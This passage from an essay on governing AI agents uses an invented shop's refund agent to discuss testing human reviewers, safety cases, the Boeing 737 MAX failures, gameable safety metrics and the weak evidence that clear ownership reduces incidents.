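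Interviews are a useful start, but they can't replace these tests. Kim and colleagues wrote questions for each role to find out whether people carry out their duties, and tried them on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on the housing system. But someone may sincerely tell an interviewer that they can stop the agent, not knowing that their access has expired.

### Testing the people who approve actions

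A reviewer can also be formally in charge of approval but have no practical ability to judge independently. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They propose checking whether reviewers have enough time, expertise, evidence, authority and organisational protection. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

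If the shop's staff approve 98% of the refunds they review, the agent may be very accurate or the staff may not be reading them. The shop could find out which by planting ten wrong refunds in the review queue over a month, all payable to a test account. A team that catches only 70% of errors would have less than a 3% chance of catching all ten, so a perfect score would be good evidence of careful review. If staff miss several, the shop should find out why before blaming them. The screen may not show the original price, or staff may have only ten seconds for each case.

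### Safety cases

These tests check one person or connection at a time, whereas a safety case covers the whole system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to industries such as carmaking and healthcare.

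The author starts with a claim about the whole system and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The shop's main claim might be that its agent won't cause a serious loss by overpaying customers. The table shows part of the argument.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every price reaches the model with its unit | Test orders before each release | Agent lead |
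| The payment tool blocks any refund larger than the original payment | An attempted $4,000 refund on a $40 order | Payments lead |
| Staff can stop payments within ten minutes at any hour | An unannounced drill | Support manager |
| The payment company can hold transfers already in its queue | A promise in the contract, but no test | Payments lead |
| The model reads the current refund policy | None | Operations director |

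The last two rows show why it helps to start from the whole system. If the shop had collected test reports from each part's owner, every report might have been good, but nobody would have had to write one about the policy document or the payment company's queue. Because the main claim depends on both, the author has to find evidence about each or write "none".

The argument also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for frontier AI because it gives no argument linking its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model may fail hacking tests because it lacks the ability, because the tests were badly built or because it had the wrong tools. Whoever writes the case has to rule out the last two explanations.

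Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection to safety cases for frontier models, in which developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, rely on decisions they made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of their case. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the case early and update it until they retire the system. This is good advice for a harness or a payment tool, whose engineers can explain each design choice. It is harder to follow for a trained model, because developers don't choose its behaviours one by one. The case for such a system may have to depend more on limits outside the model.

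A safety case can also become "paper safety", an exercise that approves what an organisation had already decided to do. Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. That answers only part of the objection, since someone hired to argue that a product is safe still has a reason to overlook evidence that it isn't.

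Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning determined critics to attack such arguments. They caution that experiments with an assigned devil's advocate have found limited effects when the others know the dissent isn't genuine. In the shop, the safety lead should pick the claim they most doubt and test it, instead of writing objections to every claim.

### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues compare AI development with disasters in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other fields. They argue that people in the organisations involved often knew about the hazard beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on it.

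Organisations tend to underestimate danger when knowledge is scattered among teams. Managers may also multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts and be reassured by the tiny result, even though the parts affect one another. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, but the launch went ahead.

On incentives, they point out that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't prevent an accident. An organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will stop a release, or people will argue about each one under deadline pressure. Google's reliability engineers use an error budget for this, an agreed amount of failure after which new features have to wait. Managers can usually override it, but they then have to explain why in a written review. The shop's automatic pause after a wrong price on its test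 order follows the same principle, as long as nobody may switch it off to meet a sales target.

Traceability means being able to follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision that produced it. Software tools automatically record every change to the code, but developers often record the reasons haphazardly, if at all. An investigator could easily find out when the shop's daily cap became $100,000, but a year later might be unable to find out who chose that figure and what losses they considered, unless the payments lead had written this down.

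### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates all three lessons. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how false readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

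Boeing staff had warned of the danger years earlier. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and concluded that this could be "catastrophic", according to Fortune (2020). Several Boeing employees who represented the regulator's interests inside the company knew of this, but nobody reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. In 2015 one such representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS unsafe. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*. An auditor who traced either warning would have found that the hazard remained.

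The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that switching off that power had solved the problem, so the next crew didn't know about the fix.

Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. AirInsight reports that Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. According to a 2013 company email, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact".

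The House Transportation Committee found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An organization chart would have shown a qualified person in the role, and only asking that person what MCAS did when a sensor failed would have exposed the problem.

The regulators had trouble seeing the whole function too. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that an international review found Boeing's certification documents long and fragmented, and that they never presented the function as complete and integrated. After the crashes, Boeing supplied an integrated safety assessment of the system. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) adds that Boeing also had to explain how its analysis of hazards to the whole aircraft fitted with its analysis of individual failures. A safety case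 would have required this kind of argument before the first flight.

The comparison with AI is weak in several respects. MCAS followed fixed rules, so engineers could have worked out exactly what it would do with a false reading. Nobody can fully predict a large model's behaviour, so an owner who had to understand it completely could never approve anything. Aircraft designs also change slowly and need a regulator's approval, while the shop may change its prompt every week without anyone certifying it. Failures may also be harder to spot than a plane crash, since an agent might overpay customers for days before anyone notices.

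Hindsight is a problem for all of these lessons. After a disaster, investigators search for ignored warnings and usually find some. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. Nobody examines a successful aircraft that closely, so these cases can't show how often companies ignore similar warnings and no accident follows.

### The cost, and a version for ten people

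The five tests are cheap compared with the losses they could limit. The shop and these figures are invented. Each quarter, the random picks might take one hour of staff time, the night call half an hour, the stop drill five hours, the warning trace four, and the checks of seven owners' budgets and authority three and a half. That makes 14 hours a quarter, or 56 a year. At $100 an hour, the tests would cost $5,600 a year, about as much as the agent would overpay in one minute after the change to cents. Each stop drill would also delay a few refunds.

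A full safety case takes much more work, because someone has to write it, challenge it and revise it after each important change. The shop could begin with the one claim about overpayment and add others later.

A ten-person firm can manage with less. Suppose it runs a similar agent that handles 50 refunds a day, averaging $40. It needs these things:

- one owner who controls the money, probably the founder, and a deputy who can stop the agent without asking
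- one page listing each connection and the most destructive action its credentials allow
- a daily limit of $2,500, enforced by the payment tool
- a stop drill every three months, run from the deputy's phone
- a shared file of warnings, with the owner's decision beside each one

The firm's normal refunds total $2,000 a day, so the limit would block even the first mistaken refund of $4,000. The founder can own every connection and the firm can do without a separate safety lead, but someone other than the founder still needs to question the arrangement. The firm could ask its accountant or an engineer from another small firm to run the tests once a year. Kim and colleagues have published their interview questions and assessment forms, which would save that person some preparation.

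How much evidence a firm needs depends more on the possible harm than on the number of employees. A ten-person firm whose agent advises patients about medicines needs far more evidence than this list provides. If it can't gather that evidence, it should give the agent less power or not deploy it.

### Measures that people can meet without reducing risk

When managers reward staff for improving a measure, staff may find an easier way to improve it than making the system safer. Kroll and colleagues call one version of this "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation makes itself look safe without changing what it does. They add that a large number of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none.

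| Measure | How to meet it without reducing risk | A harder measure to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of connections with an owner | Put one manager's name on every row | Share of randomly chosen connections whose owner staff can name and reach |
| Share of refunds that a person approved | Approve them without reading | Share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Number of stop drills | Announce them and use a test copy | Time from an unannounced call to the last payment |
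| Number of warnings closed | Mark them "not a bug" | Share that led to a change or a written reason for leaving things alone |

People can still learn to pass the harder measures. If the auditor always calls on the last Sunday of the quarter, the support manager will stay awake that night. The shop should therefore vary the dates and the planted errors. It also shouldn't tie anyone's bonus to the number of incidents, because the easiest way to lower that number is to stop reporting them.

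Meeting a legal standard isn't proof of safety either. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules were flawed.

### Whether clearer ownership reduces incidents

No study has shown that clearer ownership lowers the rate of AI incidents. Kim and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether a better process causes better results, and say that testing such a claim would take long-term research across several fields. Kroll and colleagues found little research even on whether companies' documentation of their AI systems makes those systems safer.

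The closest evidence is a survey of about 500 organisations in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, and those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. But the scale measures an organisation's practices, not how much harm its systems cause. Governance is one of the five things it covers, so clear ownership may itself raise a firm's score. Firms that spend more on responsible AI also score higher, which could explain some of the gap. About 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident, but McKinsey doesn't compare incident rates between those with and without clear owners.

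In an earlier survey, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, 22% of the companies that had invested in responsible AI reported fewer incidents as a benefit. This was their own impression, and it concerns investment in general, not ownership.

Incident counts are also hard to compare. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, almost six times McKinsey's figure for AI incidents, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Clear ownership could also raise the count at first, because an owner who looks for problems will find and report more of them.

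A convincing study would have to be large. If 8% of organisations have an incident each year and clear ownership halves that to 4%, researchers would need about 550 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice McKinsey's whole sample. A large company could get evidence sooner by assigning connection owners to a randomly chosen half of its teams, planting the same harmless faults in every team's systems, and comparing how long each team takes to find and stop them.
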